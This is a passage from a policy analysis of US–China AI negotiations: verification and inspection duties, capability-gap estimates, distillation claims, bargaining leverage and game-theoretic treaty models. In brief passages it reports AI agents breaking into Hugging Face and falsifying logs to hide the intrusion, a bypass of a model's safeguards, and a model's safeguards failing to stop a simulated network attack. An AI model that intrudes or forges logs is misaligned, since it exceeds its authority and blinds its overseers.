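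Equal numbers of visits would cause a different imbalance. Ten inspections a year in each country would cover a much larger share of China's machines than of America's, and China would have fewer places to hide a violation. Neither way of counting is obviously fairer.

Access to models is unequal in the other direction. Chinese companies increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and modify, while their main American rivals keep their weights closed. American testers can therefore examine many leading Chinese models as closely as they like without asking permission. Chinese testers can at most send questions to a closed American model and read its answers, and often they can't do even that. Anthropic, for example, bars Chinese-controlled companies from its services. According to Bloomberg's sources, Chinese officials worry that Mythos could be used against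 their country and question why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes.

This is the best support for Liu's request that American companies go first. It also makes Cai's ban on audits of weights seem less strict, because the weights of open models are already public. The ban still matters for models that Chinese companies have not released, and for training data and engineering methods, which are not published with the weights.

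An American negotiator would point out that a developer cannot recall an openly released model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and that any of them can strip out its safeguards. The Chinese side discloses more of its models but has less control over what others do with them, so Washington may ask for duties on release that would hardly affect closed American models.

### A ladder of duties

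The two governments could take on matching duties one at a time, starting with those that reveal least. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but China's record of the meeting adds little detail, so it is unclear how far they mean to go. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire thinks September's results, the dialogue and the incident channel, may already be close to the most that relations allow.

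| Duty | What the United States reveals | What China reveals | Do Cai's limits allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Which risks worry it | Which risks worry it | Yes |
| Incident notice | How its most advanced agents fail | How its models fail, and how closely the state watches companies | Yes |
| Exchange of test methods | A larger stock of tests | What it can and cannot measure | Yes, if both sides write them |
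| Parallel tests of own models | Abilities of closed models | Abilities of unreleased models | Yes, if neither side's results become the standard |
| Chip counts | Size and place of most of the world's AI computing | Domestic chip output; smuggled and rented chips | She does not say |
| Inspection | Potentially everything in a laboratory | Potentially everything in a laboratory | Not if it reaches weights, data or engineering |

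Experts have already done much of the work of building a shared vocabulary. Tsinghua's CISS and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). They published separately, so there are still two glossaries. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents, which shows how much two countries can compare without either disclosing anything new.

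A definition can still favour one side. If the two countries agreed that "dangerous autonomy" begins at a level only American models have reached, every duty attached to the term would at first bind only American companies. Delegations may therefore argue as hard over the wording as over a limit.

**Incident notice.** Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood that the channel was already running. But Yuyuan Tantian still listed the reporting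 rules as a matter to negotiate in the November round.

Some incidents would be much harder to report than others. The CCTV programme also covered a CNN report that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after a chatbot helped an intelligence analyst misidentify its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked again just before the operation and found the error. If the ship had been Chinese, Beijing would have had a strong interest in hearing about it. But a full account would have revealed how American intelligence uses chatbots and which ships it watches.

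A government can also share only what it knows. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, they tried to hide the break-in by falsifying the logs. A reporting channel that relied on company records would have missed the attack until someone noticed the forgery. The government sending the reports would not have acted in bad faith, but the country receiving them might not believe that.

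Cai explicitly permits the exchange of test methods. Xiao Junyong, writing in Beijing Review (2026), goes a little further and proposes joint approaches to risk classification, safety assessment and red-teaming, with mutual recognition of standards. Sharing a test can reveal sensitive information. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains questions about making pathogens. A developer who has the questions in advance can also train a model to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score would bring restrictions.

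The two sides can reduce this risk by sharing the format of their tests but not the questions. Each would describe what a test measures, how many attempts the model gets and how the score is calculated, and would write its own questions in that format. This is probably close to what Cai means by interoperable formats.

Even general conversation about testing shows a rival where a country's expertise is thin. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommend the talks partly because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sound argument for sceptics in Washington, but a Chinese security official could use it as a reason to send people who know little. After the Geneva talks, some Americans complained that China had sent such a delegation.

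Under parallel testing, each country would test its own models by an agreed method and give the other the results. CNA notes that China relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards and outside testing, and has not taken up the idea, favoured by Anthropic, of embedding independent monitors inside AI companies. Parallel testing would suit that system because each country's testers would stay at home. It would also reconcile Yuyuan Tantian's demand for audits of American companies with Cai's refusal of audits of Chinese ones, since each government would audit its own companies.

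The weakness is that the results are hard to check, and open weights make this harder for one side than the other. If a Chinese laboratory reported that its open model could not write working attacks on software, American testers could download the model and test the claim. If an American company said the same of a closed model, Chinese testers would have to take its word. Washington could narrow the gap by letting Chinese testers put a limited number of questions to a closed model under supervision. American companies would probably object, because they suspect Chinese laboratories of using such access for distillation, but a few hundred answers would be of little use for that. Without such a step, both sides would have the same formal duties, but only the Chinese side could be caught lying.

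Limits on training compute would require each side to know roughly how many advanced chips the other has and where they are. Cai's list of forbidden audits covers weights, datasets and engineering parameters but not chip counts, although her warning about cloud services might cover them.

Washington would learn more from a count than Beijing would, even though most of the chips are American. Nvidia publishes its sales, and much of the world already follows the building of American data centres. A Chinese declaration would show how many working chips Huawei and others produce, which is what an American official would most want to know when deciding how tight to make the export controls. It would also have to include chips that are not supposed to be in China. If smuggling supplies as much of China's compute as the Institute for Progress estimates, Beijing would be admitting to it in an honest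 count, and an American prosecutor could use the admission. Beijing would want a promise of immunity first, and Congress would be unlikely to give one. Malaysia would have to agree to any count of the chips that Chinese companies rent there, and it is not a party to the talks.

A count gives the number of machines, but inspectors would need access to the data centres to find out what the machines are doing. Cai's limits apply most directly here, and her wording allows two readings. She may object only to one-sided audits, in which case mutual inspection is open to discussion, or she may object to any foreign audit of a model's insides. Liu's remark that the two countries need not share model parameters favours the stricter reading, because it does not depend on who inspects whom.

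Under that reading, inspection would depend on methods that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a training run exceeded an agreed size, without showing the inspector anything else. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compares AI with three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those that states managed under nuclear treaties. One preparation is to develop affordable and secure ways to check hardware without exposing private information. Another is to build an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents in place, so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they have the will to do so. The two governments have not announced any plan to do this work together.

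Washington would probably refuse full inspection before Beijing did. Chinese inspectors inside OpenAI or Anthropic would be close to the most capable models in the world, and Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead. Cai wrote her ban on auditing weights and training data to protect China from American examiners, but in 2026 American companies have more to lose from such audits than Chinese companies do.

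## The capability gap and the sources of leverage

What each side would give up by opening its laboratories depends partly on the capability gap between the two countries, and there is no agreed way to measure that gap. The figures published in 2026 range from near equality to a sixteenfold gap, mostly because they measure different things. A negotiator can therefore cite a credible figure for almost any position.

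### How far behind the models are

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each test, Epoch estimates how capable a model must be to score 50 per cent and how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the level of capability that best explains all of the model's results.

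That average covers the years up to about the end of 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are four months behind closed ones. Most of the best open models are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the national gap, but Chinese companies also keep some strong models closed. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range is 148 to 159 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, and 155 to 166 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later.

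*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in hacking ability alone. AISI found that the strongest open model in June 2026 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. It matched American models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released seven months earlier in simulated attacks on whole networks. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the shorter lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump made by Anthropic's Mythos.

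Careful testers can reach different estimates of the gap for the same model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April across a range of subjects and put it about eight months behind the frontier. AISI put the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks.

The smallest estimate of the gap comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. It uses Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. This is the 2.7 per cent gap that the Fudan researchers cited against Bessent. The percentage means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 to every score, the ranking would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent. Arena's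 scores work much like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. Users like the two models' answers almost equally, but that is a poor guide to whether either model could break into a network.

The AI Index also counts 50 notable American models against 30 Chinese ones, according to the summary in Caixin Global (2026). The gap in investment is much wider. Heffernan puts private AI investment in 2025 at US$285.9 billion in the United States and US$12.4 billion in China, though China's state-backed funds complicate the comparison. He also reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the biggest American cloud companies would spend about US$764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and the biggest Chinese ones about US$102 billion.

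### Months of models, multiples of chips

The size of the American lead in compute also depends on what one counts. Epoch's figures for capacity added since 2022 put it at about seven to one. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned with AI risk, puts it at roughly 16 to one. McGuire's 2 per cent figure for Chinese output implies 50 to one, but it covers only one year and leaves out the foreign chips China already has.

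A sixteenfold gap in chips can coexist with a gap of about half a year in models because the resources behind the best models grow exponentially. If those resources grow at the same rate in both countries, a fixed ratio between them corresponds to a fixed delay. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress estimate that 16 times the training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so the estimate implies that effective compute (more chips plus better methods) doubles about every three and a quarter months. At that rate, a sevenfold advantage would give a lead of about nine months and a fiftyfold advantage about 18. This is roughly consistent with McGuire's estimate, which expects a lead of 18 to 24 months if Washington closes the loopholes in its controls.

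The actual lead is about half of the predicted 13 months. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, but Chinese companies have also made up for a shortage of chips by renting Nvidia processors abroad and learning to use fewer. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who says Moonshot built its own software system, Mooncake, because it lacked chips. Following is also easier than leading, since the leader has already shown which approaches work.

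Test scores don't fully capture the importance of chips, because companies also need them to serve users. Liu (2026) reported in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within two days of launching its Kimi K3 model, when demand overwhelmed its computers. Two countries with equally good models could therefore still differ greatly in what they could do with them. In a crisis, a government with 16 times the compute could run many more copies of its model, for example to search a rival's software for flaws.

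### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 16 July, Moonshot, a Beijing company with about 300 employees, announced Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. K3 soon topped Arena's ranking for building web pages, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the best American models on sale. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

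K3 did worse on other tests. The Decoder reported that it scored about 39 per cent on the hardest problems in Epoch's mathematics benchmark, against close to 90 per cent for some American models. The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its hacking ability together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3, given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

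K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, but the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone had given it access to their networks.

The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains part of the confusion in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests, none of which covered hacking or serious mathematics, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. The blogger applied the method behind Epoch's index to preliminary results and estimated that American companies had reached K3's level four to five months earlier. Most published figures report this backward-looking gap.

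The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's best American model. For Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, the blogger estimated nearly nine months if the fastest-improving Chinese companies keep to their trends, with a range of roughly six and a half to twelve and a half. It is longer because Anthropic's models have been improving faster than the Chinese ones. This is the relevant figure for a government that wants to know how long it has before a rival gets Mythos-like hacking tools, but it is a forecast and so less certain.

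After the launch, Washington and Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which Moonshot denied. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had named Anthropic's models as the source. The Decoder also argued that K3's weak hacking results fitted the accusation. The results could be weak because American companies block most requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about it. But the results would also be weak if Moonshot had simply not trained K3 to hack.

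*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claims. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results could not be explained "through distillation alone". That still allows for some distillation, and scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for at least some of China's progress, but that nobody outside the companies knows how much.

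If access to American models accounts for half of Chinese companies' catching up, American companies can slow them by guarding that access, and Washington could offer to relax those restrictions in a deal. If the catching up is mostly the work of Chinese companies' own engineers, the United States has much less to withhold.

### What each side can withhold

A country that leads in AI can still have little to threaten its rival with, and a country that trails can have leverage because it controls something else the rival needs.

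| Held by | Source of leverage | How its holder can use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips and chipmaking tools | Refuse or delay licences | China is building replacements and restricts some imports itself |
| United States | Rented computing power | Require data centres abroad to turn Chinese customers away | A model trained before the cut-off still works |
| United States | Closed models | Bar Chinese users, or offer them supervised access | China's own models become good enough |
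| United States | The American market | Ban Chinese models | American companies that rely on them would pay more |
| China | Rare earths | Withhold export licences | Other countries open mines, and Washington can retaliate |
| China | The Chinese market | Refuse American chips or farm goods | Chinese laboratories go short of chips |
| China | Open-weight models | Release stronger ones, or hold them back | China cannot recall them and is exposed to them too |
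| China | The race itself | Decline to slow down | It works only on a government that wants to slow down |

Access to models is the newest source of American leverage. Earlier in 2026 the US government briefly put export controls on the models Mythos and Fable, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed Mythos's hacking abilities. It also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, Fortune reports. The government can also grant limited access. Chinese officials have questioned their country's exclusion from Mythos, so letting Chinese experts use it under supervision to find flaws in their own hospitals' software would be a real benefit.

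The American market gives China leverage because Chinese models are now common there. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models that run on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly spending on AI from US$1 million to US$100,000 by switching to a Chinese model. The Trump administration might ban such models, but these companies would bear much of the cost. But Beijing cannot switch the models off, because American companies already have copies.

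China's market gives it less leverage over chip sales than it once did. Nvidia already earns so little from selling the H200 there that a Chinese refusal to buy would hardly hurt it. American soybean farmers are more vulnerable to a Chinese boycott.

China's open-weight models expose the United States to misuse whether or not China intends it, and AISI calls that risk "persistent and irreversible". Past releases give China no bargaining leverage because it cannot take them back, but it could offer to test future models before releasing them or to keep the most dangerous ones closed.

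Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and used to advise the US government, doubts that Beijing sees the releases as a threat it can use. According to The Decoder, he attributes 75 per cent of its tolerance of them to "strategic blindness" about AI risk and the rest to a shortage of chips for serving customers. The shortage would make open Chinese models partly a product of American export controls.

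How much leverage China gains from threatening to keep racing depends on whether Americans want to slow down. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If he is right, China could make a longer slowdown possible by joining it, which would give American advocates of slowing down a reason to bargain with Beijing. The Trump administration has shown no wish to slow down, so for now the threat gives China little leverage in the official talks.

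### How rare earths changed the trade talks

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and electronics, and the United States can get some products made from them only from China. When Trump imposed new tariffs on China in April 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare-earth magnets and related products. According to *Dispatch from Beijing*, an account of a visit that November by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the restrictions threatened the wider American economy.

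Beijing announced further restrictions on 9 October 2025, ostensibly in response to the American rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, though the Atlantic Council thinks China had probably planned them for a long time. The White House moved quickly to ease tensions, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. They agreed to a truce under which Washington suspended the affiliates rule and Beijing suspended its October controls, each for a year.

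The two governments described the result differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and called this the "de facto removal" of every control China had imposed since 2023. China's commerce ministry promised only to suspend the measures of 9 October and to "study and refine specific plans". Beijing therefore kept the older controls as a threat and could still decide how generously to issue licences.

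A few weeks later, the delegation organised by the Atlantic Council and the Hoover Institution met senior Chinese officials involved in the negotiations. The officials were very satisfied with the state of relations. According to the account, their confidence came from their leverage from rare earths and Trump's friendliness towards Xi. For months they had felt that Trump or Bessent would agree to a plan, only for another department to surprise them with a new restriction. Now they seemed to think they were dealing only with the friendlier side. The remote-access rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 with Bessent's backing suggests they were too optimistic.

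An Atlantic Council author concludes that, from Beijing's point of view, rare earths brought China to "a state of parity" with Washington. Chinese AI models were still months behind American ones, but this leverage gave Chinese officials good reason to expect equal standing. China also used it to get a technology restriction suspended, which no Chinese demand about AI has achieved. Now that AI falls under the trade mechanism, either side can bring rare earths into AI discussions.

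China's leverage from rare earths has limits. The truce did not stop Washington from issuing the remote-access rule, and although Beijing warned of countermeasures, it did not break the truce before the summit in Shenzhen. Cutting off rare earths again would put China's tariff relief at risk. The United States is also working with allies on other sources, though the Atlantic Council expects China to undercut them on price, as it did in earlier decades until rival mines closed.

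### If the gap closes or widens

In mid-2026 the gap seemed to be closing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's research arm put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of around 3 per cent. Percentages on different scoreboards are not comparable, but the shrinking Chinese lag in hacking reported by AISI also suggests the gap is closing. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) adds that China has dozens of strong AI companies where the United States has three champions. Sanctions on one Chinese company would leave many others at work.

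By late November the evidence suggested that the gap was widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that the lag could grow to nine months. In September, Mozilla had estimated three to six months for open models. Zhipu had reportedly delayed new models because it had lost access to chips, and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. On one widely used index, Anthropic's latest model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, although the index's methods had recently changed. K3 had ranked third on the same index in July.

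Part of this movement comes from the timing of model releases. The gap narrows when a Chinese company releases a strong model and widens when an American one does, so a single month's figure is a weak basis for a treaty. The trend also depends on which index is used. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on that popular index in late 2027, but found no crossing point on Epoch's broader index.

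If the gap closes, American chips and models will give the United States less leverage, and defenders will get less warning before hacking tools like those of Mythos become freely available. China would also have to control models at home that are as dangerous as America's. If the gap widens, China will depend more on what the United States can withhold, and Americans who want to slow down will have more room to do so. The size of the gap also affects the details of an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a seven-month American lead to work out when limits on AI should end, and warns that the signatories' incentives may be sensitive to that figure.

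A larger lead may not make Americans more willing to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it felt comfortable slowing down. She writes that nobody had a clear answer, and that policy implied a larger lead was always better. She thinks many Americans treat China's robots, its energy supply or a surprising model as proof that it is about to win, even when tests repeatedly show its best models months behind American ones.

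The remote-access rule will soon provide better evidence about the capability gap. Data centres that already rent chips to Chinese companies have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, so the models Chinese companies release after that will show how much they depended on rented computing power.

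## How a gap changes the bargain

A country that is ahead expects to do better without an agreement than one that is behind, so it will ask for more in return for signing. Political scientists worked out this logic for wars, and several recent papers apply it to AI. The models rest on assumed payoffs and cannot predict what Beijing or Washington will do. But readers can use them to check, premise by premise, the common claims that a bigger American lead gets China to negotiate on better terms and that China will sign nothing until it has caught up.

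### What each side gets without a deal

A country's outside option is what it expects to get without an agreement, which in talks on limiting AI means continuing the race. A government will sign only if it expects the agreement to be at least as good as its outside option. Economists call this the participation condition. The surplus is what remains after both sides receive that minimum, and it comes from the losses the agreement avoids.

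Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that because war is costly and risky, there are peaceful settlements, under very broad conditions, that rational states would both prefer to fighting. Many scholars had thought that such states sometimes fight because no settlement would suit both. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version of the argument. Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of its value. A can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Together these come to 1 − *d*, while peace leaves the whole 1 to share, so the surplus from peace is *d*.

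Suppose A would win a war 80 per cent of the time and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. A expects 0.64 of the original value from war and B expects 0.16, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 0.64 and 0.84. If A's chance of winning falls to 50 per cent, the range becomes 0.4 to 0.6. The gap in strength determines where the range lies, but its width stays at 0.2 because it depends only on how much war would destroy. On this account, a weaker state can always find a deal it prefers to war, though it gets less than it would if it were stronger.

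States sometimes fail to agree because they misjudge the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about who is stronger. Suppose state A puts its chance of winning a war at 80 per cent, but state B puts its own at 40. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, A will demand at least 0.72 of it and B at least 0.36, which together exceed the whole. If war would destroy a fifth, the minimum demands add up to 0.96 and a deal is still possible. The more war would destroy, the more the two sides can disagree about the gap and still reach an agreement.

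Better information can make agreement less likely. Powell notes that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of Hitler's aims, because it concluded that it would not satisfy him. Talks that gave Washington a clearer view of China's AI programme, or Beijing a clearer view of America's, could harden either government's position in the same way.

### When power is shifting

Powell thinks the deeper problem is commitment. No higher authority makes states keep their agreements, so a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep accepting today's terms.

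An invented example shows how this can prevent a deal that both sides want. Two states bargain over a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both prizes, but fighting destroys a tenth of their value. The leader would have an 80 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 40 per cent chance next year.

- If the leader fights now, it can expect 1.44.
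- If it keeps the peace, the most the follower can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the follower needs to leave it only 0.36, which is all the leader could then expect from fighting. That comes to 1.36, so the leader fights now.
- A split that gave the leader 0.75 in both years would be worth 1.5 to it. The follower would get 0.5, more than the 0.36 it can expect from a war now.

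Both sides would prefer that split to war. But next year the follower could expect 0.54 from fighting, so it would not settle for 0.25, and the leader knows this. If the leader's chance of winning fell only to 60 per cent, it could expect up to 1.54 from keeping the peace and would not fight. Powell finds that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies several kinds of war.

In the AI race, "fighting" mostly means refusing limits and trying to outrun the other side. An American official who expects China to catch up soon may prefer slowing it down now to signing an agreement that China could reopen later from a stronger position. Chip controls are a mild form of this preventive action. Powell's analysis also covers bargaining over things that themselves change the balance of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. It therefore applies to proposals to trade chips for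 safety commitments, because every batch China received would strengthen its bargaining position in the next round.

The shift could also run the other way. If American companies came close to superintelligence, China would lose power, and Washington could not credibly promise to share the benefits afterwards. Rendall and colleagues write that states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have sometimes started preventive wars. They see reasons to doubt this would happen over AI, since leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself quickly.

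### A model of signing a treaty

Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to an AI treaty in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their report concerns a proposed secure processor that would be attached to an AI chip and could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for. In an appendix, they ask whether two rival blocs would sign a treaty that relied on such chips, and whether they would then keep it.

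They set the value of a treaty that both sides keep at 1 for each. If one side breaks it, the other side does the same once it finds out, and an unrestricted race follows. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability *r*, which is worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, the side that cheated first wins with probability *w*, and winning is worth *U*. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

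*U* × (1 − *r*) × *w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable value for *U*. A state that valued every extra piece of territory and wealth equally might put it between 2 and 10, and one that was content with what it had would put it near 1. They set *r* at 10 per cent or more, partly because the median of 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, the treaty holds as long as the cheat's chance of winning stays below 74 per cent. Detecting cheating quickly helps by keeping that chance close to 50 per cent.

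They add that above a certain level of risk the treaty holds no matter how good the cheat's chances are. They print that level as 1/*U*, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*. If *U* is 1.5, the treaty holds once the risk exceeds 33 per cent, rather than the 67 per cent their printed formula gives.

Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to sign as another round of the same game, except that one side starts ahead and so has a better chance of winning. They write that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning may still find the treaty worth joining. With *U* at 1.5, that is true only if the risk is above about 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in their main example. If the leader isn't interested, they suggest, the follower could offer concessions that make the treaty worth more to the leader.

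The model's weakest assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. The assumption matters most for the follower, which mostly expects to lose. If losing is bearable, the follower has a better alternative to a deal than it does in the model, so it will be harder to satisfy.

### An illustrative example

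The following example changes that assumption, using illustrative figures throughout. A catastrophe is worth 0 to each side, and a fair deal is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth 1.5 and losing it 0.3. The leader wins 80 per cent of the races that do not end in catastrophe.

If there were no risk of catastrophe, racing would be worth 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.26 to the leader and 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54 to the follower. Multiplying each figure by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe accounts for that risk. The last column of the table shows how the follower responds to a different deal, which locks in the leader's advantage and is worth only 0.35 to the follower.

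| Chance of catastrophe | Racing, to the leader | Racing, to the follower | Fair deal (1 each) | Deal that locks in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.071 | 0.459 | Leader refuses | Follower refuses |
| 25% | 0.945 | 0.405 | Both accept | Follower refuses |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.27 | Both accept | Follower accepts |

At 15 per cent the leader refuses the fair deal unless the follower adds something to it. If the follower gave up a tenth of its share, the leader would get 1.1 and the follower would keep 0.9, still about twice what it expects from racing. Powell's surplus makes this trade possible if the follower has something to give that the leader values as much as the follower does.

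In this example, beliefs about the risk matter as much as the gap. The leader who refuses the fair deal at a risk of 15 per cent would accept it if it came to think the risk was 21 per cent, or if its chance of winning fell from 80 to 73 per cent. Above a risk of one third, even a leader certain of winning would take the fair deal, so the gap no longer affects the decision. By coincidence, John F. Kennedy is said to have put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke cites that estimate to explain why governments later accepted nuclear inspections that they would otherwise have found too expensive or too intrusive.

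A leader also has a reason to hide its fears. If it admits it thinks a race would probably end badly, the other side knows the leader will settle for less. American officials who play down the danger may be sincere, but they would have a motive to do so either way.

### What the example leaves out

These figures leave out China's demand for equal standing. Suppose that signing a deal dictated by Washington would hurt Beijing's prestige enough to lower the deal's value to it by 0.1. The deal that locks in the lead would then be worth 0.25 to China, which would refuse it even at a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. Without that loss, China turns down the same deal at a 25 per cent risk by a margin of only 0.055. A gain in standing worth slightly more than that, perhaps from drafting half the text, would be enough to make it sign, and Washington could grant this while giving up very little.

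Distrust would be a bigger obstacle for the leader than for the follower. Suppose the risk is 25 per cent, the deal is fair, and a side whose partner cheats is certain to lose the race that follows. The follower should sign if it sees at least a 23 per cent chance that the leader will keep its word. The leader needs to be 93 per cent sure of the follower, because the fair deal is only slightly better for it than racing. This may help explain why American sceptics talk so much about verification. In a related result, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a paper on competing companies, finds that when the danger is high, each company would stop if and only if its rivals did, and that poor monitoring then turns the race into a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to give up.

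The example also treats each country as a single actor. Powell describes cases in which domestic factions cannot commit to a division of the benefits, and the two states end up in a conflict they would have avoided if each had been united. A chips-for-safety deal would have this problem in both countries, since it would set Alibaba against Huawei, and Nvidia against the officials who wrote the controls. No one in Washington can promise that the next president will honour the deal, either.

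Third parties can lower the value of an agreement for both signatories. Finke worries most about a state that stays outside the agreement, acquires enough chips and catches up while the signatories hold back. If Beijing and Washington thought this likely, a fair deal between them would be worth less than 1 to each.

### Would a bigger lead bring better terms?

The claim that a bigger lead brings China to the table on better terms has an old pedigree. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes that racing ahead makes a country safer, traces the idea to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He argued that a clear imbalance of power prevents conflict because the stronger side does not need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to try. Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

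1. A bigger American lead lowers what China expects to get without an agreement.
2. China will therefore accept terms that favour the United States more.
3. The United States will still want an agreement.
4. China will not respond to falling behind by taking more risks.

The example supports premises 1 and 2. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 80 to 90 per cent, racing at a 25 per cent risk is worth only 0.315 to the follower, so the follower will now accept the deal that locks in the lead. But the premises are less secure outside the example. A better American model does not reduce China's leverage from rare earths. It may also matter less to a government that cares more about using AI throughout its economy than about having the best model.

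Premise 3 is doubtful. The same change raises the leader's value of racing from 0.945 to 1.035, so the leader now refuses the fair deal it would have accepted before. Zilan Qian's conversations in Washington about how big a lead is enough also suggest this.

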